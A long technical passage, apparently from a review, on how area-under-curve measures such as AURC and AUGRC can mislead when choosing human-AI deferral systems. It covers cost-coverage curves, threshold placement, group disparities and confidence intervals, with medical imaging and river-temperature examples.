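| SWAG (samples of network weights) | 0.067 | 0.390 | 0.090 | 0.369 |
| Deep ensemble (several networks) | 0.068 | 0.390 | 0.079 | 0.380 |

At the same hospitals, temperature scaling ranks only fourth by AURC, but Konuk and colleagues found that it outperformed the other methods when each worked with doctors at its own best coverage. SWAG and the deep ensemble have the two best AURC scores but rank near the bottom by joint F1 area.

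This is good evidence that choosing a method by AURC can lead to the wrong choice, but weaker evidence that temperature scaling helps. The joint areas at the same hospitals differ by at most 0.006, and the test set had only 278 patients. Rescaling also leaves the order of confidence unchanged when a network makes a single yes-or-no decision about one image. It could change the order here only because the networks made predictions for images while the evaluation was by patient. Much of its advantage over ordinary training may therefore be due to chance.

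In the results for new hospitals, the joint areas differ more between methods, and AURC ranks the methods in almost the same order, with only the last two reversed. Leaving out the doctors' answers therefore didn't always change the ranking much, but the researchers could not have known from AURC alone when it would.

### A few confident errors dominate AURC

AURC has another defect, which would remain even if the human never made a mistake. Let e(j) be 1 if the machine is wrong on its jth most confident case and 0 otherwise. As *UtilityBench* (2026) shows, AURC is a weighted sum of these errors:

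AURC = Σ α(j) · e(j)

α(j) = (1/n) · (1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/n)

The weights rise steeply towards the most confident cases. If the machine's most confident answer is wrong, the selective risk is 100% when it keeps one case, at least 50% when it keeps two and at least 33% when it keeps three. With 10,000 test cases, that single error adds about 14 times as much to AURC as an error in the middle of the confidence ranking. According to *LxCIM*, critics objected in 2016 that the accuracy version overemphasizes confident predictions.

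In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) demonstrate the problem with three confidence scores that each rank 20 predictions. The first two have the same accuracy and the same ROC area for detecting errors, but the second has a better AURC. The third has a lower accuracy and a lower ROC area than the first, but also a better AURC. We constructed the following example to show the same pattern. Position 1 is the most confident prediction, and the last column gives the area that Traub and colleagues propose instead of AURC, defined below.

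| Score | Positions of wrong answers | Accuracy | ROC area | AURC | Proposed area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 18, 19, 20 | 80% | 0.75 | 0.195 | 0.060 |
| Second | 13, 14, 15, 16 | 80% | 0.75 | 0.077 | 0.060 |
| Third | 12, 13, 14, 15, 16 | 75% | 0.73 | 0.106 | 0.081 |

The wrong answer ranked first contributes 0.180 of the first score's AURC of 0.195. The other three errors, correctly ranked last, together contribute only about 0.015.

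The same thing happened on the CIFAR-10 test images. Traub and colleagues compared Deep Gamblers, in which a network learns its own score for when to abstain, with a measure of uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout, which makes repeated predictions with parts of the network switched off. Deep Gamblers was more accurate and ranked its errors better, but AURC favoured the dropout method. Only four of Deep Gamblers' 446 errors caused the first four peaks in its risk-coverage curve, up to a coverage of about 0.27. The images it got wrong with the most confidence were ambiguous or mislabelled. AURC can therefore penalize a network heavily for mistakes by the people who labelled the test set.

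Changing the measure often changed which confidence score ranked first. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 scores on six datasets by AURC and by their own area measure, and the top three differed on five of the six. On CIFAR-10, Deep Gamblers' abstention score ranked eighth by AURC and third by their measure, while the dropout method went from fifth to seventh. Each measure's rankings were stable when Traub and colleagues resampled the test sets 500 times, so chance differences between test images are unlikely to explain the changes.

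The usual AURC also counts every error as equally harmful. *UtilityBench* proves that two systems can make errors at the same positions in the order, and so have the same AURC and excess AURC, even though one system's errors do much more harm. In the Columbia River example, a missed warm day would add no more to AURC than a false alarm at the same position. Replacing the error count with a different loss fixes this, as Ding and colleagues note, but most papers that report AURC for classifiers count errors.

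### The generalized area assumes a perfect human

Selective risk does answer one useful question: if the machine decided this patient's case, how likely is it to be wrong? Traub and colleagues accept it for describing a system at a single operating point. Their objection is to averaging it over many. They instead divide the machine's errors by the number of all cases, including those it rejects:

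generalized risk at coverage k/n = (machine errors among the k cases kept) / n

The area under this curve is the AUGRC, short for *area under the generalized risk-coverage curve*. An error now adds the same amount, 1/n, at every coverage where the machine keeps the case. Its weight falls in a straight line with its position, so the most confident error counts only about twice as much as one in the middle. If M is the machine's error rate, Traub and colleagues derive

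AUGRC = M(1 − M)(1 − ROC area) + M²/2

This is the formula the previous section gave for the area under a cost-coverage curve when the human never errs. The two areas are equal because the system cost then includes only the machine's errors on the cases it keeps. Traub and colleagues describe AUGRC as the average rate of undetected failures and don't mention a human, but counting rejected cases as free of errors amounts to assuming that whoever takes them over is always right.

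AUGRC therefore removes AURC's excessive weight on confident errors, but like AURC, it makes deferring everything look best. The generalized risk never rises as coverage falls, and it reaches 0 when the machine defers every case.

AUGRC also adds no information beyond the ROC area when it is used to compare confidence scores for the same system. Jiang and colleagues considered it as an independent check on their comparison of two such scores for a disease-ranking system. One score was the system's rating of its first suggestion, and the other was the gap between its ratings of the first two. The system's answers are the same with either score, so M is fixed, and the formula makes AUGRC fall linearly as the ROC area rises. The two measures must therefore rank the scores identically. Jiang and colleagues confirmed the formula on their own results to within 0.00001 and concluded that AUGRC could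 not serve as a separate check. AUGRC is more useful for comparing models that differ in accuracy. In the DenseNet example of Ding and colleagues, we calculate that AUGRC rises from 0.39% to 0.43% with the 300 extra errors, so it correctly ranks the original network as better.

Each mistake the human makes adds to the area according to the weights from the previous section, so a mistake on an early deferral adds the most. The table shows the effect for the ten cases.

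| Order | AURC | AUGRC | Added by human errors | Cost-coverage area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.113 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Expert-aware | 0.156 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Confidence | 0.129 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Random | 0.400 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The confidence score does better than the expert-aware score on AUGRC, as it does on AURC. Counting the human's errors on C and E reverses this ranking, because the confidence score defers C first and E fourth, while the expert-aware score defers C fifth and E last.

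If the human is equally likely to err on every case, including the human's errors adds half the human's error rate H to the expected area, whatever order the cases are deferred in. AUGRC then ranks systems correctly, although it understates their cost. But cases that are hard for the machine are often hard for people too. Konuk and colleagues observed that doctors made more errors on patients about whom the model was less certain. If a score defers those patients first, the human's errors add more than H/2.

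The addition is smallest, H²/2, when the human's errors come last in the order, and largest, H − H²/2, when they come first. It can therefore change the difference between two systems by up to H(1 − H). On CIFAR-10, the 13 scores that Traub and colleagues tested have AUGRCs between about 0.0041 and 0.0056, a range of 0.0015. The simulated annotator in Mozannar and Sontag's experiment on the same kind of images was wrong 4.8% of the time, so the addition could change the difference between two scores by up to 0.046. A thirtieth of that could move the best of the 13 scores to last place, so ranking them for use with such an annotator would require the annotator's answers.

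## When is the system with the better area the wrong one to choose?

The system with the better area is the wrong choice if its advantage lies at deferral rates the team will never use. In the ten-case example, the expert-aware and confidence scores have the same cost at deferral rates of 20% and 30%, although their areas are 0.17 and 0.25. Only 0.01 of the 0.08 difference comes from deferral rates up to 30%. A team that always reviews three cases in ten would be worse off choosing the expert-aware score for its better area if it had to collect human answers to build that score.

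### Curves that cross

A system with the better area can also make more mistakes at the deferral rate the team uses. Suppose a third score, the delayed score, defers the ten cases in the order F, G, A, B, D, C, H, I, J, E. Its first two deferrals correct no errors, but it then defers all of the machine's correctable errors and leaves E until last. Its area of 0.21 is better than the confidence score's 0.25. With three deferrals, however, it leaves three errors and the confidence score leaves two. The two curves cross at a deferral rate of 35%.

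If one curve is never above the other, its system is at least as good at every staffing level, and comparing areas identifies the right one. If the curves cross, each system is better at some staffing levels, and the area shows only which is better on average over the whole range.

Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *SIEVES*, give an example from question answering about images. They trained a small model, the selector, to predict whether a larger model's answer is right and to judge whether the parts of the image that the larger model zoomed in on support the answer. They compared it with an otherwise identical selector trained only on whether answers were right, using 15 combinations of answering model and dataset. Under a strict error limit chosen for each dataset, the first selector let the larger model answer more questions in all 15 combinations, but it had the better AURC (the area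 under the selective risk curve) in only 13.

In one of the two exceptions, Google's Gemini-3-Pro answered questions about high-resolution photographs. The simpler selector had the better AURC, 0.035 against 0.044 for the other selector. But when at most 1% of the answers could be wrong, it allowed answers to only 4.5% of the questions, against 14.4% for the other. Out of 1,000 questions, that would be 45 answers against 144, so one or two confident errors could account for the gap.

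Jiang and colleagues found a similar conflict between their two confidence scores for matching medical terms to database entries. One score, the gap between the top two ratings, was better over the curve as a whole. The other, the top rating alone, was ahead by 8.2 percentage points at 10% coverage, although they had too little data to tell which score was better there.

### The Columbia River study

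In these examples every error counts the same, but in the Columbia River study by Yu and colleagues some errors are worse than others. They combined weather records from Portland's airport with measurements of the river's flow and height at The Dalles, from 1996 to 2024. Their model predicts whether the water is warmer than 18°C, without using the water temperature or the date. They trained it on days before 2011 and tested it on 1,208 days from 2015 onwards, all between August and November, when salmon migrate. It was right on 92.7% of them.

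Every policy uses the same model, and the main comparison assumes that the reviewer is always right. As before, a missed warm day costs 100 units, a false alarm 3 and a review 1.

One policy uses the model's own confidence, and another uses a learned risk score, which estimates the chance of an error from six kinds of signal, including confidence, disagreement among the model's components and how unusual the day is. The learned score ranks errors better, with an ROC area of 0.889 against 0.869, but using it costs more per day (0.567 units against 0.416). Two learning-to-defer methods adapted to the fixed model cost 1.048 and 1.310 units per day, more than the 1 unit per day for reviewing every day.

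The learned score would have the better area if the area were based on plain accuracy. With a perfect reviewer and equal error costs, the area depends only on the model's error rate and the ROC area. Using the formula given earlier, we calculate areas of about 0.0102 for the learned score and 0.0115 for confidence, where lower is better.

### Two thresholds instead of one

The cost-minimizing rule for this river needs two thresholds. Let r be the chance that the model's label is wrong. Keeping the label costs r times the cost of that kind of error, and a perfect review costs 1. If the model labels the day safe, an error would be a missed warm day, so the system should defer when

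100 · r > 1, or r > 0.01

If the model labels the day warm, an error would be a false alarm, so it should defer when

3 · r > 1, or r > 0.333

Suppose the model labels one day safe with a 5% chance of error and another warm with a 30% chance. Reviewing the first day saves 4 units on average, which is the expected saving of 5 minus the review fee of 1. Reviewing the second loses 0.1 units on average, because the expected saving is only 0.9. Yet if the area counts all errors equally, a score gets a better area by deferring the second day first.

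We can also write these thresholds in terms of p, the estimated chance that the day is warm. If p is accurate, the system should send a day to review when p is between 0.01 and 0.667. Muric and Minton (2026) show in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* that when accuracy is the goal, the best band for a fixed number of reviews is centred on 0.5, because a perfect review then prevents an error with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. Here, the unequal costs move the centre to about 0.34. Muric and Minton also find that the band can be lopsided when the goal is a high F1 score.

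Plotting the right costs removes this problem, but the area still doesn't show whether the threshold is badly placed. A threshold of 0.01 works well only if small risks are estimated very accurately, and the learned score was trained on only 1,195 days, with about 98 errors among them. The score sent more days to review than the confidence rule did, and the extra reviews account for 0.130 of the 0.151 difference in daily cost.

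Yu and colleagues also removed the thresholds and forced every score to review the same share of days, ranked by expected saving. The best score changed with the share:

| Share of days reviewed | Score with the lowest cost |
|---|---|
| 5–10% | Rejector trained on the raw weather and river data |
| 15–20% | The confidence rule from the main comparison |
| 30–50% | Selective classification, another confidence-based method |

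These curves cross even though they use the right costs, so no single average could pick the best score for every team.

The study is weaker evidence about which score is better in general. The cost gap comes to about 182 units over the test period, less than the cost of two missed warm days. When Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison with other models, the learned score had the lower cost for 6 of the 13 models, counting the original. When they deliberately made a model overconfident, the learned score cut the cost from 1.478 to 0.566. The ranking of policies also depends on the illustrative error costs. With a miss set at 5 units instead of 100, the learned score cost slightly more than using the model's labels without review (0.275 against 0.268).

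### Why areas from different papers are not comparable

The area depends on the machine, the human and the test cases, so changing any of them can affect it more than switching deferral methods. In the river study, replacing the perfect reviewer with one who is right 70% of the time raised the learned score's cost from 0.567 to 1.994, even though the same days went to review.

The choice of answering model matters as much. Rodriguez and Rohrbach used their selector unchanged with three answering models on the same photographs. The last column of the table shows our calculation of the selector's improvement over a random order, as a share of the improvement a perfect order would give.

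| Answering model | Accuracy | AURC | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Reasoner | 68.4% | 0.181 | 52% |
| o3 | 82.0% | 0.093 | 53% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 90.1% | 0.044 | 59% |

The AURC falls by three quarters from the first row to the last, mostly because the answering model is more accurate. The selector's ranking improves only a little, but a reader who found the first and last areas in separate papers could easily credit the selector for the fall. *When should we trust the annotation?* reports a relative area of this kind, which makes comparisons across models fairer. These comparisons can still mislead, because one model's errors may be easier to detect than another's.

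Datasets also define a correct answer differently. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) uses four common datasets with human answers. The correct label is the majority vote of three annotators for hate speech and of 30 for galaxy images, while CIFAR-10H uses the original image labels. An annotator whose vote helped decide the correct label will agree with it more often than an outsider would, especially when there are only three votes, and this makes the human end of the curve look better than it should.

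Papers can also calculate the area differently. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* divides the area by the width of the coverage range, while some partial areas are left undivided. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce an earlier result about language models, but the original paper didn't state the coverage range for its area. The original paper gives an area of 0.068 for a perfect ranking of 300 problems, of which the model got 63% right. The area should be about 0.01 if the range stopped at 73.7% coverage, as another clue suggested, and we calculate about 0.079 for the full range, so the published number fits neither. The reproduction therefore computed the area over both ranges, and for one of its models a result held only over the shorter one.

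A fair comparison needs the same test cases, correct labels, human answers, error costs and coverage range.

### Who is deferred

The overall curve is an average of the curves for each group of cases, weighted by the group's size. If a group makes up 3% of the cases and its error rate rises from 10% to 20% at every coverage, the area rises by only 0.003. Two systems with equal areas can therefore have very different error rates on a small group.

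Machines often defer a much larger share of rare classes than of common ones. In *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) tested 18 methods on 44 datasets. On seven datasets where the rarer of two classes made up at most a quarter of the cases, they measured that class's share of the cases the machine kept. At 70% coverage, this was less than half the class's share of all cases for 11 of the 18 methods. For example, if the machine keeps 70 of 100 cases, and the rare class makes up 20% of all cases but 10% of those kept, the machine keeps 7 of the 20 rare cases. It defers 65% of the rare class and 21% of the common one.

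Pesenti and colleagues found the same pattern in three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where the rare class made up 3.2% of the training images. At 90% coverage, the methods deferred 38% to 48% of the rare cases but only about 10% of all cases. To test whether rarity was the cause, the researchers removed part of one class from the training data of other datasets. On the hate speech data, that class's share of the deferred cases rose from about half to about 90%.

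Deferring more of a rare class can be sensible. A clinic, for example, may want a radiologist to read most images that show a dangerous disease. But a method can also improve its accuracy by neglecting the rare class. *AUC-based Selective Classification* (Pugnana and Ruggieri, 2023) shows the harm on credit data with 6.7% positive cases, using the area under the ROC curve to measure how well a model separates positive from negative cases among those it keeps. As coverage fell from 99% to 75%, this area fell from 0.861 to 0.738 with an ordinary confidence threshold, but rose from 0.868 to 0.904 with the paper's own method, which targets ROC area. Across the paper's experiments, methods of this kind were less accurate on the cases they kept, so a coverage-curve area based on accuracy would tend to favour the threshold, even though a lender who needs to rank applicants by risk would be better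 off with the other method.

The machine can also harm a group by keeping too many of that group's cases. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studied models that rely on misleading cues. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It may then be confident and wrong about untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis, and a system that defers only when confidence is low will not pass their cases to an expert.

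On all five datasets, average accuracy on the kept cases rose as coverage fell. Accuracy for the worst-performing group fell on one dataset, both rose and fell on three, including the X-rays, and rose slowly on the fifth. On that fifth dataset, which concerns pairs of sentences, halving coverage raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the second-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%.

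Jones and colleagues then constructed a reference with the same numbers of right and wrong answers at each threshold as the real system, but spread without regard to group. The reference therefore had the same average curve and area, yet the worst group did substantially better under it. They reduced the disparities by training the models to be about equally accurate for every group before any deferral, but this requires knowing each training case's group.

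Unequal deferral rates alone don't prove that a system is unfair. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined models that predict how students will answer mathematics questions. At 80% coverage, they abstained on 19–22% of cases in each gender group, but on 15–18% for younger students and 22–29% for older ones. The paper attributes the higher rates for older students to harder questions. Whether this difference is acceptable depends on how well the human handles the deferred cases, so a developer should check each group's deferral rate and final error rate at the planned operating point.

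### When the area is still useful, and what to use instead

Someone who develops a deferral method usually doesn't know who will use it or how many reviewers they will have. Traub and colleagues defend using areas to develop methods. They argue that progress requires measuring performance across all thresholds, because a result at one threshold can be misleading about the others. Ding and colleagues add that administrators can use the curve to choose an operating point.

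The area is also less sensitive to chance than a single point on the curve. In the ten-case example scaled up to 1,000 cases, the area for a random order varies about half as much as its cost at a coverage of 0.5. These are good reasons to use the area to screen methods, but they matter less once a hospital knows how many X-rays its radiologists can read.

A hospital that can review only a fixed number of cases should compare the systems' costs at that number. Muric and Minton do this by choosing the two thresholds that give the best result within a limit on reviews. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports both the area and the error rate at 80% and 90% coverage, which is useful to both developers and users.

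If the number of reviews varies within known limits, a partial area over that range is more suitable than the full area. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, apply the same idea to disease prevalence, averaging the cost of errors only over the rates a clinic might plausibly see. They also note that researchers in decision curve analysis, a method for judging medical predictions, have avoided taking areas, even when neither curve is better throughout.

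Other organizations start from a limit on errors. Pugnana and colleagues describe a bank that could set the coverage by the size of its staff, or could ask how many loan applications the model can decide without too many costly mistakes. To answer that question, the bank needs to find the highest coverage at which the cost stays within a target. In their tests, the best method let the model decide 99.9% of cases when the permitted error rate equalled that of always guessing the most common class, but only 56% at a tenth of that rate. The 56% was still about 40 points more than the worst method achieved.

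The table applies these measures to the ten cases.

| Measure | Expert-aware | Confidence | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full area | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Cost at a deferral rate of 30% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Average cost at deferral rates from 0 to 30% | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Highest coverage with a cost of at most 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The delayed score ranks second by full area and last by every other measure. A stricter limit of 0.1 would change the last row. The expert-aware score would reach a coverage of 0.6 and the delayed score 0.5, while the confidence score would never meet the limit.

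## Will a deployed system behave as its curve says?

A deployed system behaves as its curve predicts only if, with a threshold chosen in advance, it defers about the same share of cases, and the same kinds of cases, as it did in testing. The curve comes from sorting a complete test set by score, so the point at coverage 0.7 shows what happens when exactly the highest-scoring 30% of cases go to the human. A clinic can't select cases this way because it has to decide about each X-ray when it arrives, before it knows the scores of later ones. Instead, it fixes a threshold and defers every X-ray that scores above it.

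As Soen and colleagues describe, developers commonly score a set of validation cases and choose the threshold that would have deferred the target share of them. The share deferred later will differ somewhat, even if the new cases are of the same kind. For a target deferral rate τ, n validation cases and N new cases, the standard deviation of the difference is about

√( τ(1 − τ) · (1/n + 1/N) )

If the target is to defer 30% of X-rays, the threshold is set on 500 validation X-rays, and 100 new ones arrive each day, the standard deviation of the daily deferral rate around the target is 5 percentage points. The radiologist would therefore receive between 20 and 40 X-rays on most days. The daily variation averages out over a year, but the error in the threshold, about 2 points here, remains until someone resets it.

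### One method, several curves

Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts*, raise two objections to curves made by moving a threshold. The first is that sorting requires all the test cases at once, which is impossible when each case must be decided separately. Setting the threshold on validation data largely solves this problem. The second, more serious objection is that the curve depends on the coverage for which the system was trained.

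They trained their own method on Chaoyang, a set of microscope images of tissue, once with a coverage target of 0.6 and once with 0.2. Moving the threshold on each trained system gave two quite different curves. A researcher who draws several such curves and publishes the best one makes the method look better than it is. For example, if five equally good training settings have areas that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of the five will look about 0.012 better than average. Choosing the setting on validation data and reporting its area on separate test data avoids this bias.

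### Training for a coverage target

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to train a separate model for each coverage level. Their system has a gate that assigns a probability to each way of handling a case: the machine alone, one of the experts alone, or the machine combined with one of the experts. The training loss averages the losses of these options, weighted by the gate's probabilities. Because the experts usually do better than the machine, training on this loss alone would drive coverage towards zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a penalty:

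β · [ max(0, ε − average probability of "machine alone") ]²

Here ε is the target coverage and β is a weight that grows during training. The penalty is zero once the average probability reaches the target. Earlier methods adjusted coverage through a cost setting, and Zhang and colleagues say that small changes to that setting often pushed coverage to 0% or 100%.

Zhang and colleagues trained models for targets of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, with three runs each, and added the same constraint to the rival methods. Their method was the most accurate at every coverage level on every dataset. The table shows the areas under the accuracy-coverage curves from the paper's 2024 preprint, as percentages, where higher is better.

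| Dataset | Experts | New method | Best rival | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 3 synthetic | 88.88 | 81.17 | 7.71 |
| HAM10000 (skin) | 2 synthetic | 91.49 | 90.15 | 1.34 |
| Galaxy Zoo | 2 synthetic | 93.57 | 92.67 | 0.90 |
| Chaoyang | 2 real | 84.79 | 83.02 | 1.77 |
| Chaoyang | 3 real | 88.91 | 87.93 | 0.98 |
| MiceBone | 8 real | 85.27 | 82.47 | 2.80 |
| Chest X-rays, airspace opacity | 3 real | 91.53 | 90.14 | 1.39 |

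The largest gain by far is on CIFAR-100, where each synthetic expert is always right on a third of the broad categories and wrong half the time on the rest. The gains with real experts are 1 to 3 points.

The constraint can't explain these differences, because it applied to every method. Some of the advantage comes from combining human and machine answers, which ordinary deferral doesn't do. When Zhang and colleagues removed that option, the area under their curve on Galaxy Zoo fell to 92.37, almost the same as the 92.38 of an earlier method that only defers. On MiceBone it fell to 84.05, still above the earlier method's 82.31.

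If each coverage target needs its own model, five targets with three runs each require 15 trained models per method and dataset. Moving a threshold would require only three. A clinic that wants to change its coverage also has to switch models or train a new one. The penalty strength needs tuning too. On CIFAR-100, the strongest setting gave clearly lower accuracy at low coverage.

The penalty also doesn't guarantee the target coverage, because it acts on the average probability of "machine alone", while the deployed system takes whichever option has the highest probability. Zhang and colleagues print the gate's output for five Galaxy Zoo images from the model with a 40% target. The probabilities of "machine alone" are 0.40, 0.20, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.80, an average of 0.29, but the machine decides alone on only the last image, so coverage is 20%. If the gate gave "machine alone" a probability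 of 0.40 and another option 0.59 on every image, the average would meet the target but coverage would be zero. Across the whole Galaxy Zoo test set, the average probability matched the coverage levels, so the problem may be small in practice, but a developer still has to count the cases the machine decides alone.

### What a threshold-swept curve is still good for

A curve made by moving the threshold accurately describes one trained system. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* similarly states that the older curves, which leave out the human, represent every solution a developer can build from a given classifier and score when coverage has a lower limit. A hospital that has bought a model and can't retrain it has exactly these options, so it needs this curve. A curve made by retraining the model would show performance the hospital can't obtain.

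The swept curve also keeps the machine's answers fixed, so it is better for comparing two deferral scores. It is misleading when a paper presents it as a training method's performance at every coverage. To show that performance, a developer can draw one swept curve for each training target and mark the coverage at which each system would run.

### A good order with a badly placed threshold

The area depends only on the order of the cases, so it is the same wherever the threshold lies. In the ten-case example, the expert-aware score has an area of 0.17. Suppose a system using this score defers every case that scores above zero. If four cases score above zero, the system cost is 0.1. If the scores are all too low and only case A remains above zero, the cost is 0.3. If they are all too high and every case is above zero, the cost is 0.2.

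Correcting the scale of the scores helps to place the threshold but often leaves the curve unchanged. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, study the gap between a machine's accuracy on the cases it keeps and the best accuracy possible at the same coverage. They attribute the gap to noisy labels, an overly simple model, ranking errors, chance variation in finite data, and imperfect training or changes in the data. Temperature scaling makes the stated confidence more accurate but rarely changes the order of the cases, so it does little to close the gap.

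Rescaling can matter more when the deferral score compares the machine with the human. Suppose the machine's estimated error rates on two cases are 30% and 50%, and the human's are 10% and 35%. The estimated gains from deferring are 20 and 15 points, so the system defers the first case first. If the machine is overconfident and its true error rates are 45% and 75%, the true gains are 35 and 40 points, and it should defer the second case first. Correcting the machine's estimates would improve both the curve and the threshold.

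A model can get better at ranking cases by confidence while its stated confidence becomes less accurate. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* compares a single network with an average of two networks on 917 cell images. The average had about half the area under the selective risk curve (0.0022 against 0.0045, lower is better), but its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the single network. The better ranking helps a clinic that always refers the least confident 20% of images, but not necessarily one that refers every image with a stated confidence below 95%.

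A synthetic experiment by Montreuil and colleagues shows how much accuracy a system can lose by deferring on the wrong cases. There were ten classes and four experts. On 60% of cases, the machine could only guess, while one expert, who varied with the case, was right 93% of the time and the other three 37%. On the remaining 40%, the machine was right 99.8% of the time and the experts 5%. The best possible system therefore has a coverage of 0.40 and an accuracy of 95.7%. *Regret* is a system's error rate minus that of the best possible system.

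| Training loss | Best expert chosen when deferring | Coverage | Accuracy | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate outputs for classes and experts | 100% | 0.397 | 95.7% | 0.0008 |
| Asymmetric softmax | 100% | 0.330 | 89.4% | 0.064 |
| One-vs-all | 100% | 0.349 | 87.6% | 0.082 |

All three methods ranked the experts perfectly, yet two of them had about 80 and 100 times the regret of the best. Their cost-coverage curves may still have been imperfect, because those depend on how a method ranks cases, not experts. The two worse methods mainly deferred too often. The asymmetric softmax deferred 67% of cases, so at least 7% of all cases went to an expert although the machine was almost certain to be right. Each such deferral raised the expected error by about 0.95. Averaged over all cases, that comes to 0.066, which is practically all of the method's regret. For one-vs-all, the same calculation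 accounts for 0.048 of the 0.082 regret, and its results varied greatly between the three runs.

Coverage and regret don't show whether a stricter threshold would have fixed the two systems, because that depends on how they ordered the cases. The problem did not appear in another of Montreuil and colleagues' synthetic tasks, with two experts, where all three methods had a regret of 0.003 and almost exactly the right coverage.

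### Learned deferral compared with uncertainty estimates

In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) tested how easily developers can control the deferral rate, using 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. Two methods learned when to defer, and five others deferred when the model's estimated uncertainty exceeded a threshold. They trained ten models with different cost settings for each learned method, and tried 200 thresholds on one trained model or group of models for each uncertainty method. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on healthy and glaucoma images, among the images that the machine kept.

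Wundram and Baumgartner found that small changes to the cost settings greatly changed how often the learned methods deferred, and they had trouble finding any setting that gave a high deferral rate. Both learned methods began by deferring the right images, but accuracy on the remaining images declined after about 15% deferral for one method and 40% for the other. As deferral increased, accuracy rose steadily for three of the uncertainty methods, including plain confidence and SWAG, but fell steadily for Monte Carlo dropout.

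With the uncertainty methods, small changes in the threshold sometimes made a system jump to deferring every image. One method, a Bayesian neural network, gave uncertainty values so small and similar that useful thresholds differed only in the fourth or fifth decimal place. A cost-coverage curve doesn't show this problem because it depends only on the order of the values. In a clinic, a slight drift in these values could send every patient to the doctor.

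One learned method took a shortcut: it mostly deferred images with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. The evaluation leaves out the doctor's answers, so it may make this shortcut look worse than it is. Without deferral, the method detected 44% of glaucoma images. Suppose it deferred 90 of 100 such images and detected glaucoma in two of the other ten. Its accuracy on the glaucoma images it kept would fall to 20%, but with a reliable doctor the system would miss glaucoma in 8 images instead of 56. The shortcut is still a poor basis for a deferral rate, because the rate would rise and fall with the proportion of patients who have glaucoma.

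Wundram and Baumgartner then added blur or noise to the test images. The learned methods became even more sensitive to their cost settings, and lowering the cost of deferral sometimes made one of them defer less. With noise, the method that had learned the shortcut consistently deferred images it would have classified correctly, and only SWAG and the Bayesian network kept improving with deferral. Blur did less harm. On photographs from a camera that was new to the models, none of the methods classified well enough for a test of deferral to make sense.

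These results favour uncertainty estimates for this task, but they cover only one dataset and two learned methods. The comparison also put the learned methods at a disadvantage, because each point on their curves came from a newly trained model. Moving a threshold on one learned model or training for a coverage target would have avoided some of the instability.

### How precisely a test set determines the area

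The area measured on a test set estimates the area over all the cases a system might see. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) study such estimates for AURC, the area under the selective risk curve, in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*. They show that the usual estimate is biased in general but approaches the true value as the number of test cases, n, grows, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as √(ln n / n). Tests on samples of 8 to 1,024 cases confirmed this.

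Part of the error in an AURC estimate comes from estimating how much weight each case should have. The most confident cases have the most weight, and their weight estimates also have the largest errors. In a test set of 1,000 cases, Zhou and colleagues' formula gives a mean squared error about 500 times larger for the weight of a case in the top 0.1% by confidence than for that of a case in the middle.

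The area under a cost-coverage curve has much less bias because its weights change in a straight line. If the test cases are a random sample, its expected value is

true area + (random area − true area) / n

With ten cases, a true area of 0.17 and a random area of 0.30, the bias is 0.013. With 1,000 cases it is 0.00013.

Chance variation is a bigger problem. For 1,000 cases in the same proportions as the ten-case example, we calculate a standard error of about 0.009 for the expert-aware score, or a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.19. The difference of 0.08 between the confidence and expert-aware scores has a standard error of 0.0065 if both scores use the same test cases, and 0.015 if each has its own. Comparing methods on the same cases is therefore much more precise, but checking whether their separate confidence intervals overlap loses this precision.

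The bootstrap is a simple way to get an interval for the area. It draws a new test set of the same size from the old one, with repeats allowed, recalculates the area, and does this many times. Each draw must keep a case's score, machine answer and human answer together. The percentile method takes the middle 95% of the resulting areas, while the BCa method also corrects for bias and skew. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) compares how often the two kinds of interval contain the true value. BCa did better in all 99 tests, which covered nine sample sizes and eleven measures, including the ROC area. The tests didn't include deferral curves, so they support using BCa there only indirectly. Neither method captures the variation from retraining, and measuring that requires several training runs.

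Small datasets raise another question. Researchers often split them into five parts and train five times, testing each time on the part left out. They can then average the five areas, or pool all the test predictions and calculate a single area. On the 917 cell images, the choice made a large difference for the single network:

| System | Average of five areas | Pooled area |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.0045 | 0.0072 |
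| Average of two networks | 0.0022 | 0.0020 |

The average of two networks looks twice as good by the first measure and 3.6 times as good by the second. Pooling can rank one model's confident mistake ahead of another model's correct answers, because their confidence scales differ. The average of the five areas is the better estimate for a clinic that will use one model. But the pooled area is useful as a warning that a threshold that works for one trained version may not suit the next, even with the same method and data source.

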